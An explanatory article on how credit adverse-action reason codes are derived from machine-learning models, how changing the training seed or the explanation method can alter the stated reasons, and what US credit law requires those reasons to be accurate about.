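# What mandated explanations of automated decisions warrant when explanations vary by training seed

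## What is a reason code, and how can a training seed change it?

When a US lender refuses an application for credit, federal law requires it to send an adverse action notice that either lists the specific, main reasons for the refusal or tells the applicant of a right to ask for them. Lenders usually state each reason as a reason code, a standard phrase such as "number of recent inquiries" that the lender has tied to one or more inputs to its decision. Congress added the notice requirement to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and a federal rule called Regulation B sets out the details. The European Union and several US states have since created rights to an explanation of other automated decisions, but explanations of credit decisions have a much longer record.

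Some lenders now use a machine-learning model to make the decision, or a first pass at it, by estimating how likely the applicant is to default. If the estimate is above a cut-off, the lender refuses, and software identifies which inputs raised the estimate. The lender has 30 days from the completed application to send its notice. But a lender can train the same kind of model twice on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training, and get two models that predict defaults equally well but yield different reasons for the same person.

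### From a score to a phrase

Each input to a model is called a feature, such as the number of credit inquiries in the past year or the age of the oldest account. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), by a team at Wells Fargo, describes one procedure for deriving reasons from features. The bank later applied for a patent on the procedure.

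The lender first picks a reference profile, usually a real or composite applicant whom it would approve, because a score is high or low only by comparison. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use a profile with near-ideal values for every feature. They suggest that percentiles such as the median, or the point on the approval line nearest to the refused applicant, would be more reasonable. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on Regulation B, accepts a comparison with the average of applicants at or just above the passing score, or with the average of all applicants. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a reference close to the approval line. The notice is supposed to show applicants where they fell short of qualifying, and a profile far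 above the approval line is a poor guide to that.

Next, the software splits the gap between the two scores among the features. Credit models tend to contain several features that measure nearly the same thing, so Nair and colleagues group related features into factors and give each factor a single share. The lender then ranks the factors and reports the top few. The CFPB doesn't set a number, but it advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

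The Wells Fargo demonstration used 50,000 simulated card customers and set the cut-off at a 25% chance of default. One refused applicant had an estimated chance of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference profile. Credit age accounted for 59% of the gap between their scores, inquiries for 36%, and balances and utilisation for the rest. The notice would therefore list credit age and number of inquiries.

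In the last step, turning a factor into a phrase, the lender must still choose the words. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, point out that a large share for a "revolving credit" factor does not settle whether the problem is a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation (the balance divided by the limit). The wording need not be specific either, since the CFPB's commentary accepts "length of residence" with no indication of whether it was too short.

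### Dividing the gap

The usual tool for splitting the gap is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the gains of a cooperative game. Start from the reference profile and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how far the score moves at each switch. If features interact, the movement depends on the order of switching, so go through every possible order and take the average. That average is the feature's Shapley value, and the Shapley values of all the features add up exactly to the gap. For a model $f$ with a set $K$ of $n$ features, an applicant $x$ and a reference profile $r$:

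$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq K\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[f(x_{S\cup\{k\}};r)-f(x_S;r)\Big]$$

Here $f(x_S;r)$ is the score of a composite applicant who has $x$'s values for the features in $S$ and $r$'s values for the rest. The bracket is the change in score when feature $k$ switches to $x$'s value after exactly the features in $S$ have switched, and the fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which that happens. SHAP is a family of widely used methods that compute or estimate these values.

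When the score is a plain weighted sum, $f(x)=b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_nx_n$, the bracket comes out the same whatever is in $S$, and the whole formula collapses to weight times distance from the reference:

$$\phi_k=b_k\,(x_k-r_k)$$

When features interact, averaging their contributions can change which reasons a notice lists. Shanklin and colleagues give the case of an applicant whose short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the score but add nothing separately, while delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Averaging assigns 2 each to history and utilisation, so a two-reason notice lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the utilisation alone would lower the score by the full 4. If the utilisation figure was a clerical error, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

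### Training seeds and equivalent models

Training a model involves a good deal of chance. A neural network starts from random weights, goes through the training records in random order, and often trains with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. Boosted trees, a common model type in credit, consist of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Their training may draw random subsets of the records and break ties at random. The software generates all these random choices from a number called the training seed, so repeating the training produces the same model unless the seed changes.

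Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained sets of 100 networks while varying one source of randomness at a time. On their three tabular datasets, none of them about credit, the starting weights generally had the largest effect on which features ranked highest, even between models that made the same prediction for the same case.

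Accuracy, by contrast, barely changes with the seed. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 boosted-tree models on data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, using identical settings but different seeds. The models' AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, ranged from 0.774 to 0.781. A gap that small may well reverse on next year's applicants, so it gives a lender little basis for choosing the model that scored 0.781.

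Models like these are called equivalent. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) defines models as equivalent when nobody can justify using one instead of another. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) defines equivalence formally. Two models are equivalent if they differ by less than a set tolerance on every performance measure the developer has chosen, so equivalence always depends on what the developer decided to measure. Model multiplicity is the existence of many equivalent models that treat some individuals differently. Breiman (2001) called it "Rashomon", after Kurosawa's film of conflicting accounts of one event.

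Ganesh and colleagues also sort a developer's choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones. They class the seed as arbitrary because nobody knows what a given seed will do until the model is trained. The lender scores the applicant with the model produced by whichever seed it happened to use, and the reasons in the notice are reasons for that model's score.

### Why correlated features leave room

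A change of seed changes reason codes most easily when two features carry overlapping information. For example, people with low incomes tend to have high debt-to-income ratios, partly because income is the denominator. If these two features, suitably scaled, were equal for every applicant, only the sum of their weights would affect the score. Weights of 0.9 and 0.3 would give everybody the same score as weights of 0.3 and 0.9, and no amount of data could distinguish the two models. Real features differ for some people, so one split of the weights fits the data better than another, but only slightly. Brunet and colleagues proved that, in linear models, the range of weights compatible with a near-best fit widens as the covariance between two features grows.

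How the seed determines a point in that range depends on the type of model. In boosted trees, if debt-to-income and income are almost equally useful, random sampling decides which one the model splits on first. That feature then takes over most of what the other could have contributed, because later trees work only on the errors that remain. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, derive for an idealised case that the first-chosen feature ends up with $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. That is about 2 at a correlation of 0.7 and more than 5 at 0.9. In their simulations, the ratio at 0.9 was smaller, between 1.3 and 2.5 depending on the depth of the trees. In neural networks, the starting weights determine which feature gains the advantage. Random forests, which grow their trees independently and average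 them, spread the importance almost evenly.

Caraker and colleagues illustrate the point with a lending model in which income is the top driver in about half of retrainings and debt-to-income in the other half. They overstate the case when they conclude that the lender's notice is a coin flip. An even split requires two features that are interchangeable in the data, which income and debt-to-income are not. The rankings in their example are also averages over all applicants, whereas a notice depends on one person's values. Someone with an ordinary income and heavy debts has almost no income shortfall, so income contributes little to their result whatever weight the model gives it.

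### One applicant, two models

Suppose two models each score risk as a weighted sum of debt-to-income excess, income shortfall and inquiries, all measured from a reference of zero. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 1.4. An applicant has values of 1, 1 and 1.1, respectively.

| Feature | Value | Weight in A | Share under A | Weight in B | Share under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income excess | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
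| Income shortfall | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Inquiries | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Score | | | 1.75 | | 1.75 |

The lender refuses under both models, which give the same score. A notice with room for two reasons lists debt-to-income and inquiries under model A, and income and inquiries under model B. Both notices are calculated correctly and are perfectly faithful, meaning that each accurately represents the behaviour of the model it explains. The CFPB's commentary likewise requires notices to be accurate about the factors actually scored.

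Suppose that the debt-to-income entry was an error and the true value is zero. Under A the score drops to 0.85 and the lender approves, but under B it drops only to 1.45 and the lender still refuses. If the error had been in the income entry, the outcomes would swap. So the applicant's recourse, a change that would turn the refusal into an approval, depends on which model the lender deployed. Clearing the inquiries, by contrast, brings the score to 1.20 under both models.

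The two models' scores differ by 0.6 times the difference between debt-to-income excess and income shortfall. That difference is zero for this applicant, so the models agree. If the two features are strongly correlated, the difference is small for nearly everybody, so it would be hard to tell the models apart by testing their accuracy. Correcting the entry makes the applicant's two features differ in a way that is rare in the training data, and the models then give different scores.

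Brunet and colleagues point out that an explanation depends on the model's output for the applicant and for nearby inputs. They trained 200 small neural networks that differed only in their seeds and kept the best 3%, all between 93.3% and 93.6% accurate. For some inputs, the nearest decision boundary shifted considerably from one network to the next.

The example uses weighted sums to keep the arithmetic visible, but ordinary logistic regression has one best set of weights, so a change of seed alone would rarely turn a model like A into a model like B. The risk arises with boosted trees and neural networks. A lender could also group debt-to-income and income into a single factor, which would get 1.2 under both models, so the two notices would match. The applicant with the corrected entry would still score 0.85 under one model and 1.45 under the other.

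### Four sources of variation

Changing the training seed is one of four things that can alter the reasons given to the same person, and published studies do not always distinguish them. A seed change leaves everything else fixed, including the data, model type and settings. A lender that records its seed can reproduce the deployed model exactly, which helps an auditor, but the choice of seed is still arbitrary.

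Randomness in the explanation method is a separate source of variation, and it can change the stated reasons even when the model stays the same. An exact Shapley calculation needs the score of every combination of features, and the number of combinations doubles with each feature added. SHAP software therefore often uses only a sample of the combinations and of the reference records. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran the same software twice on one trained model and one refused applicant from a German credit dataset. The top factors were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the second. This kind of variation depends largely on how much computation is used. With six factors, Sudjianto and Burakov needed only 64 model evaluations per reference record to calculate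 the shares exactly. The term "explanation instability" covers changes in one person's stated reasons after either retraining the model or rerunning the explanation method.

The method is chosen deliberately, not at random. It includes the rule for dividing up interactions and, less obviously, the reference profile. In a simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov used the same model to compare one applicant, who had a recent serious delinquency and 53% utilisation, with two reference groups. Delinquency was the leading reason when the group was a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, but revolving credit replaced it when those applicants had delinquency histories more similar to the applicant's and utilisation averaging 27%.

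The choice of model family can also change the reason codes, because logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks may perform equally well but use the features differently. Brunet and colleagues separated this effect from the seed's by building two kinds of model set. One held 100 models with the same design and different seeds, and the other held the best 3% of 1,224 models from three families with various settings. Disagreement across the mixed set reveals little about the effect of the seed alone. The two effects need separating because a lender can usually give some reason for its choice of family, such as cost or ease of checking, but nobody can give one for a seed.

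## How often do equally good models give different reasons?

Equally good models often give different reasons, on the strictest measure. When Brunet and colleagues changed only the training seed, an applicant's three most influential features changed in 36% to 72% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the reference profile. One of those features switched from counting against the applicant to counting in favour much less often. Later experiments suggest that boosted trees are more stable than neural networks, and that some of the reported instability comes from the explanation software, not the model. All of these rates come from public datasets or simulations, and none of them measures the share of notices that would change.

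### A hundred seeds, a thousand applicants

Brunet and colleagues used three public datasets about risk. The first contains the Taiwanese credit card accounts that Lin and Wang also studied, with missed payments as the outcome. The second, Give Me Some Credit, comes from a competition on the data-science site Kaggle and records serious delinquency. The third, from the insurer Porto Seguro, records whether a driver filed a claim.

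For each dataset, they tried 408 combinations of settings and model type (logistic regression or one of two kinds of neural network). They trained the combination with the best average AUROC 100 times on the same records, changing only the seed. Then they calculated Shapley values under each of the 100 models for the same 1,000 people, none of whom were in the training data.

Every model got the same reference records and the same sampled combinations of features, so that the explanation software would not add randomness of its own. Two models with identical outputs would have received identical explanations, so any difference in the explanations comes from the models. The experiment was run with two references, the average applicant and a random sample of 100 records.

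Brunet and colleagues' main measure, signed set disagreement, compares the features with the largest absolute Shapley values, whose signs show whether each feature raises or lowers the risk score. Two top-three lists disagree unless they contain the same features with the same signs, in any order. A separate measure, contradicting direction of contribution, counts the cases in which some feature on either list raises the score under one model and lowers it under the other. For each person, they averaged both measures over all 4,950 pairs of models. Each average estimates the chance that the person would see that kind of change if the lender swapped one model for another from the same set.

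| Dataset | Reference | Top three differ | Top five differ | Reversal in top three | Reversal in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit cards | Average applicant | 72.1% | 88.2% | 7.9% | 20.1% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 100 records | 51.1% | 67.2% | 2.3% | 9.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Average applicant | 54.1% | 63.3% | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 100 records | 35.6% | 47.1% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
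| Porto Seguro | Average applicant | 48.1% | 67.7% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Porto Seguro | 100 records | 43.4% | 60.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

These are large numbers, but replacing only the third feature counts as much as replacing all three, so 72% doesn't mean that the lists had little in common. The models also agreed far more often than chance would predict. Give Me Some Credit has ten features and therefore 120 possible sets of three. Two unrelated rankings would pick the same set less than 1% of the time, whereas these models did so 46% to 64% of the time.

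Reversing a feature's effect is harder to excuse than swapping one feature for another. Brunet and colleagues imagine someone who learns that their existing credit lines counted heavily against them, when a trivially different model would have counted the same lines in their favour. On the two credit datasets, the effect of a top-three feature reversed in 2% to 8% of comparisons, and that of a top-five feature in 9% to 20%. The rate for a notice with four reasons, which the CFPB treats as a sensible maximum, would fall between these.

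The table also shows that the seed's measured effect depends on which reference the lender chooses. On all three datasets, the lists changed more when the reference was the average applicant, by 21 percentage points on the Taiwanese data.

The mixed sets, which held the best 3% of models across all types and settings, were even less stable. Top-three lists differed in 60% to 84% of comparisons. On the Taiwanese data, with the average applicant as the reference, list disagreement was 72% in the seed-only set and 84% in the mixed set, but top-three reversals rose from 8% to 47%. So changing the seed was enough to reshuffle the list, while most changes of direction appeared only when more than the seed varied. Model design may not have been the only cause, because the models in the mixed sets had also trained on different random subsets of the data.

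Decisions changed much less often than explanations. With a cut-off that approved half of the applicants, two models from the same set gave different decisions for 4% to 13% of them. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of how reproducible fairness audits are, reports a similar rate for a neural network retrained with a new seed. Retraining changed 2,503 decisions on US mortgage records, or 3.6% of the test set, and 3.4% to 8.0% of decisions on three non-credit datasets. People whose decisions changed would receive no notice at all under one of the two models.

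### Rerunning the explanation

Hwang and colleagues tested whether model training or the explanation software contributes more to the variation in explanations. They gave each its own seed and changed one seed while holding the other fixed. Each setup had five runs, which gave ten pairs of explanations to compare for each person. Two of their datasets were small (German Credit, with 988 records, and a diabetes dataset, with 392). The other two, Give Me Some Credit and a census-based income dataset, had about 45,000 records each. They tried five kinds of model, from a single decision tree to a version of the transformer (the neural network design behind language models) adapted to tables.

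On the small datasets, changing the training seed generally altered the explanations more than rerunning the software did. On the large ones, rerunning the software altered them more. A likely reason is that a few hundred records only loosely determine a model. If the pattern continued, the training seed would alter explanations less for a lender with millions of accounts than these public datasets suggest. But four datasets are too few to establish a trend, and the training seed in this experiment also influenced which settings the researchers selected. Even on Give Me Some Credit, one of the large datasets, Brunet and colleagues found that top-three lists differed in 36% to 54% of comparisons.

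Hwang and colleagues trained one transformer on Give Me Some Credit, kept it fixed, and reran SHAP with fresh random draws of 100 reference records. The leading feature changed in 42.9% of comparisons and the top-three set in 49%. Because the data has only ten features, SHAP could score all 1,024 feature combinations, so nearly all of this variation should come from the choice of reference records. Drawing 1,600 records instead of 100 reduced the rate of top-three changes to 19%. Researchers and lenders use small samples because large ones take much more computation. Even with 100 records, explaining the 9,000 test cases once took about 24 hours on one GPU.

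It would be a mistake, then, to quote the 42.9% as the effect of a training seed, or as typical. On German Credit, the same kind of model changed its leading feature in only 4.4% of comparisons. The refused German applicant whose top three factors changed completely between two runs was close to the worst case. Hwang and colleagues compared that applicant's rankings with a benchmark of randomly perturbed rankings, and only 0.2% of the benchmark draws were as unstable. For the median person in the German data, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

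The Shapley values moved very little from run to run, even on Give Me Some Credit. But when several features have nearly equal shares, a tiny change can reorder them. A notice lists the top features without their shares, so the reader can't tell a near-tie from a clear ranking.

Hwang and colleagues also tested a popular way to make the software's output more stable, which is to replace the random reference records with 100 cluster centres that summarise the training data. Reruns then gave nearly the same answer every time, but that answer often differed from the one the software gives when it uses the full training data as its reference. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed from the full-data top three in 89% of cases, compared with 6% for random draws. Across the five model types, the rate for cluster centres was 78% to 90%, although a mismatch between runs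 makes the comparison less clear for the neural networks. The clustered version isn't necessarily wrong, because changing the reference changes the question being asked. But a lender that tested its software only for repeatability would choose the cluster centres and not notice the difference.

### Confident scores with unstable reasons

A lender may not be able to identify the unstable cases by retraining a few times and checking whether the models agree on the risk. For each person, Brunet and colleagues compared how far the 100 models diverged on the predicted risk with how well they agreed on the top five features. On the Taiwanese and Porto Seguro data there was practically no relationship, with correlations between −0.17 and 0.23. On Give Me Some Credit, models that agreed more closely on a person's risk also tended to agree more on the features, but the correlation was only weak to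 moderate (−0.34 to −0.58). Models can agree on one person's risk and still respond differently to small changes in that person's features, and the explanation depends on those responses too.

A single model's high confidence is no better a guide to whether its explanation is stable. Hwang and colleagues compared predictions above 90% or below 10% with predictions near 50%. Those near 50% generally had less stable explanations, but on Give Me Some Credit the order reversed for several kinds of model. Only 6.7% of the people in that dataset became seriously delinquent, so most of the confident predictions are probably of very low risk. For these people every feature's share is small, and small shares are easily reordered. A lender would approve most of them and would not have to give a reason.

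### Trees, networks and mixed families

Boosted trees matter more to lenders than transformers do, and the evidence on them is more reassuring. Hwang and colleagues found that neural models often varied more than boosted trees. Lin and Wang ranked the features in each of their 100 boosted-tree models by total influence across all accounts. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. An indicator for being two months behind in the latest month came second in 93. The ranking was unstable in the middle, where one repayment indicator took 25 different positions between 15th and 61st.

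Those rankings, however, are for the whole population, not for one person. Lin and Wang also report a concordance of 0.98 across the 100 rankings, where 1 would mean identical order. Features that hardly matter raise that figure a good deal. The model had 79 inputs after the researchers split each category into its own column, and some ranked last or nearly last every time.

Which models give the most stable explanations can depend on the measure. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained models to predict whether medical shipments travelled by air or by surface, and compared feature rankings across 20 seeds. To compare two top-five lists, they divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in both. Gradient boosting scored 0.80 and a random forest 0.76, which means that two retrained models typically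 shared four or five of their top five features. A small neural network scored 0.38, or two to three shared features. The order changed when all 47 features were compared. Logistic regression was then the most stable, ahead of the tree models, because features with almost no influence kept changing places at the bottom of the tree models' rankings. For notices, the top of the list is the relevant part.

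Balfaqih and Arief also checked faithfulness by replacing each model's top five features with average values. This moved predicted probabilities by 18 points, compared with 5 points for five random features. They conclude that the disagreement between models reflects real differences and not artefacts of the software, which seems too strong. The test shows that the listed features matter to the model, but two features close together in the ranking would both pass it, and the software could still swap their order by chance. The study is also limited as evidence about seeds because its rankings are averages over 100 shipments and each new seed also redrew the split between training and test data.

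Explanations differ more when the type of model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared four tree-based models and logistic regression on 24 datasets, two of them about credit, using only cases where all five models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 pairwise comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In 76.8%, at least one of the top three features differed. Tree models agreed considerably more with one another than with logistic regression.

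In a further experiment that included neural networks, 7% of pairs of linear models fell below the 0.5 line, as did 10% of pairs of tree models and 34% of pairs of neural networks. For pairs from different families, the rate was 40% to 49%. The models in some of these pairs were not equivalent. Logistic regression was about three points less accurate on average than the boosted trees, which would give a lender a reason to choose the trees.

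Thackshanaramana compared boosted-tree models that differed only in their seeds, found identical explanations, and inferred that the variation from retraining "explains nothing". The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. The models used the default settings of XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program. By default XGBoost uses every record and every feature for each tree, so a new seed has nothing to randomise and almost certainly produces the same model again. Lin and Wang's XGBoost models did differ, so the seed must have randomised something, such as the records used for each tree or the split of the data. The 34% rate for neural networks is a better guide to what retraining can do, and Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the theory in the paper doesn't account for it.

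For boosted trees, the size of the seed's effect depends on whether the lender turns on random sampling and whether other features are nearly as important as the leading ones. In the Taiwanese data, the credit limit may be much more important than any other feature.

An experiment with text supports the idea that explanations vary less when one feature dominates. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained a language model 200 times per task with different seeds. They compared explanations only among equally accurate models and only for texts that all of those models classified alike. When every text in one class contained the name "John" and every text in the other contained "James", the explanations barely varied. When the second class was marked only by the absence of "John", its explanations were noticeably less stable,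 since no single word identified it. The largest differences in stability were between real tasks. Explanations were steadier for sorting astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for sorting news from opinion, where vocabulary is less distinctive. By analogy, a refusal based on a recent bankruptcy should get the same main reason from almost any seed, but one based on several mild weaknesses may not.

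### From top features to stated reasons

Brunet and colleagues rank features that helped the applicant together with those that hurt, whereas a notice lists only what counted against the applicant. They illustrate their measure with four features whose Shapley values are 0.4, 0.7, −0.9 and −0.1 under one model and −0.5, 0.8, −0.7 and 0.3 under another. Both models have the same top two features, feature 2, which raises the risk, and feature 3, which lowers it. A notice with room for two reasons would give features 2 and 1 under the first model and features 2 and 4 under the second, so the measure records agreement although the notices differ. It can also record a disagreement that no notice would show, if two features that helped the applicant trade places.

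Brunet and colleagues drew their 1,000 people from all applicants, and Hwang and colleagues pooled everyone in the test data, whereas lenders owe reasons mainly to the people they refuse. Refused applicants have higher scores and probably larger gaps from an average reference, which could make their leading reasons steadier. But if the lender compares them with applicants near the approval line, the gaps shrink for those who only just missed it. The published averages don't show which effect is stronger.

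The lack of grouping probably inflates the rates. The Taiwanese data contain six months of repayment status, six bill amounts and six payment amounts, and adjacent months carry much the same information. For one person in Brunet and colleagues' study, a single month's repayment status was among the top five features under many models, but it raised the risk under some and lowered it under others. A lender that grouped features into factors would probably report all six months as one reason, such as recent payment history, so a swap between two months would not change the notice. The Taiwanese dataset, which has the most obvious duplication, also has the highest rates of list disagreement in the table.

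A simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov comes closest to a test on notices. They looked only at declined applicants, grouped the features into six factors and used near-passing applicants as references. Because they generated the data, they knew every applicant's true risk and could compare the reasons from a fitted boosted-tree model with those from the true risk formula. The leading factor was the same for 93.2% of declined applicants.

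They did not compare two retrained models, but their figure limits how much two such models could differ. If each model differs from the truth on the leading factor for 6.8% of applicants, the two can differ from each other for at most 13.6%. That is much lower than the rates in the table, partly because it concerns one reason instead of three. The simulation also favoured stability. The model had 100,000 training records and ranked applicants almost as well as the true formula did, and most closely related fields were already in the same factor. Real credit files are likely to be messier.

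In the same simulation, choosing different near-passing references changed the leading factor for 32% of declined applicants, with the model held fixed. Because the commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one reference, two lenders with identical models could give many of the same applicants different leading reasons.

No published study seems to have retrained a real lender's model with different seeds and compared the resulting notices. Such a study would need the lender's training data, reference profile and factor groupings, along with a sample of the people it refused. Outside researchers rarely have access to these, but a lender could use them to count how many of last year's notices would have listed different reasons under another seed.

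## What does US credit law require a stated reason to be accurate about?

A stated reason has to be accurate about the model that scored the applicant. US law doesn't require that an equally good model would have produced the same reason. It also leaves lenders considerable freedom to decide which of the model's inputs were the main ones. In the earlier example of two equivalent models, one notice cited debt-to-income and inquiries, and the other cited income and inquiries. Either notice would be lawful if it came from the model the lender was using.

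### What the notice must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, gives applicants a right to reasons when a lender refuses or revokes credit, worsens the terms of an existing account, or won't grant substantially the amount requested. The right doesn't apply when a lender declines to extend more credit to someone who is already behind on the account. If the notice lists no reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them and the lender has 30 days to answer. Whether given in the notice or on request, the statement must contain "the specific reasons" for the action.

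Regulation B, in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, requires the stated reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal reasons for the action. A lender can't simply cite its internal standards or policies, or tell the applicant that they failed to reach a qualifying score. If a model's score led to the refusal, the lender therefore has to explain it through the inputs to that score, and a change of training seed can alter how much each input contributes.

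The CFPB's commentary requires the stated reasons to come from the part of the process the applicant failed. If the refusal is based on the model's score, the reasons must come from the factors the model scored. If the applicant passes the model and a loan officer then refuses, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model scored some of the same factors. If the score neither passes nor fails the applicant and the officer refuses after a further review, the reasons must come from both the scored factors and the officer's review. If the lender refuses automatically because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, it must name that fact.

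Changing the seed can't alter a reason that comes from an automatic rule, and it can affect an officer's reasons only by changing which applicants the officer sees. The disagreement rates in the previous section therefore matter most for lenders whose models refuse applicants outright.

### Accuracy and the deployed model

Under the commentary, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a creditor uses a credit scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors in that system, and "no factor that was a principal reason for adverse action may be excluded". These conditions all concern one past event, in which one system scored one application.

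Suppose the lender in the earlier example had deployed model A but mistakenly sent the notice calculated from model B. The notice would list income and inquiries as the main reasons. Model A did score income, so the notice would cite only factors in the system. It would still break the rule because it would omit debt-to-income, the largest reason. If the lender had deployed model B, the same notice would be correct.

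The law requires the reasons in a notice to match the model that scored the applicant, but it doesn't address the choice between equivalent models. This reading follows from the wording, which refers to the factors a creditor "actually" scored. Under this reading, a lender also can't stabilize its notices by averaging reasons over 100 retrained models while scoring applicants with only one of them. The averaged list might change less from year to year, but it could omit a principal reason for the lender's decision.

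A stated reason can be accurate even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The CFPB's commentary gives the example of "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose if it was an actual reason. An accurate notice therefore identifies the factors the model used, but it isn't evidence that those factors cause people to default.

The Act's provision on age comes closest to setting a standard for the model itself. A lender may use a scoring system that considers age only if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound", among other conditions. Equivalent models would normally all pass or all fail this test, since their measured performance is nearly identical.

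Requiring reasons to match the deployed model can produce odd results when a lender retrains. Suppose a bank replaces its model with an equivalent one and this cuts the credit limit of a customer whose record has not changed. The customer has a right to reasons unless the cut affects all or substantially all accounts of the same class. If the new model's main factors were utilisation and inquiries, a notice listing them would accurately describe what the bank scored. But both figures were the same the month before, when the old model left the limit alone. The retraining changed the outcome, and the bank could hardly list that, because a reference to its internal standards is not enough.

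### A separate list for credit scores

Many refused applicants receive a second list of reasons under a different statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Section 1681m of the U.S. Code requires anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report, including an employer, insurer or landlord, to disclose any credit score used in the decision and its key factors. The U.S. Code's *§ 1681g. Disclosures to consumers* defines these as the elements that hurt the person's score, "listed in the order of their importance". The list can include at most four factors, or five if one is the number of inquiries.

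The duty to disclose key factors is tied to a particular model even more plainly than the duty in Regulation B, since the statute refers to factors that hurt the score "in the model used". It is also more sensitive to small changes. Regulation B doesn't require a lender to rank its reasons, so two seeds that only swap the largest and second-largest factors could lead to the same notice. The key-factor list would change, because the law requires the factors to be listed in order of importance.

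How much this matters depends on who built the score. The definition of a credit score covers any number that a lender derives from a statistical tool to predict credit behaviour such as default, so it appears to include scores from a lender's own model. It excludes the scores of automated mortgage systems that also consider factors such as the down payment. If the score comes from a credit bureau, the lender does not control the seed, and every lender that buys the same version gets the same model.

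Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender can't satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's requirement to give reasons for its decision by disclosing a credit score's key factors or the fact that it obtained a credit report. An applicant may therefore get one list that explains a bureau's score and another that explains the lender's decision. Both lists can be accurate and still differ because they describe different models.

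When someone asks a credit bureau for their score, the bureau must warn them that the lender may use a different scoring model. But they would not learn from this warning that a single lender could have trained many equally good models on the same data.

### Two approved methods, two lists

The commentary doesn't prescribe a method for selecting reasons. A CFPB sample notice for refusals based on credit scoring lists insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience and the number of recent inquiries as "the reasons you did not score well compared with other applicants". As described earlier, those other applicants can be the near-passing group or all applicants. Either way, the reasons are the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the group's average.

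The two can disagree even for a simple scorecard, in which each factor earns points and the total decides. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and an applicant scores 65:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Near-pass average | Shortfall | All-applicant average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 32 | 12 |
| Utilisation | 30 | 38 | 8 | 50 | 20 |
| Recent inquiries | 15 | 27 | 12 | 20 | 5 |
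| Total | 65 | 100 | 35 | 102 | 37 |

A two-reason notice lists credit history and inquiries if the lender uses the near-pass average, and utilisation and credit history if it uses the all-applicant average. The reasons differ even without machine learning or a training seed. The CFPB treats both methods as compliant, along with any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to either.

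For a scorecard like this one, the commentary's calculation amounts to a Shapley calculation. Nair and colleagues show that the shortcut for weighted sums extends to any sum of separate terms, so a factor's contribution is the applicant's points for it minus the reference profile's. If the lender averages this difference over everyone in the comparison group, it gets the shortfalls in the table with the opposite sign.

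The commentary averages people's points, but a lender could instead average their features and then score that composite person. The two approaches agree if points rise in a straight line with each feature, but can differ if they don't. The commentary's approach is closer to comparing the applicant with a sample of records than with an average applicant. In the experiments by Brunet and colleagues, the top features changed less from seed to seed when the reference was a sample of records than when it was an average applicant.

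When the reference is the nearest point on the approval line, the explanation shows the smallest change that would have been enough for approval. But Nair and colleagues warn that the line is uncertain because the lender estimates it from data, and that a reference that differs for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers. This reference is also more sensitive to the seed than a fixed profile, because retraining can move the line as well as the contributions.

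Whatever the method, the lender need not explain how a factor counted. It can list "utilisation" without disclosing whether the shortfall was 8 points or 20, or even whether utilisation was too high or too low. Readers can usually guess the direction, but only if the model behaves as they expect. This is one reason to favour monotonic models, in which a rise in a given feature can only push the risk one way. Nair and colleagues list monotonicity among the desirable properties of a credit model.

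### When factors work together

The commentary's example methods assume that each factor has its own score. In a machine-learning model with interactions, a factor doesn't have its own score because its effect depends on the values of other factors. The lender then has to decide how to attribute joint effects to individual factors, and that decision can change every reason on the list.

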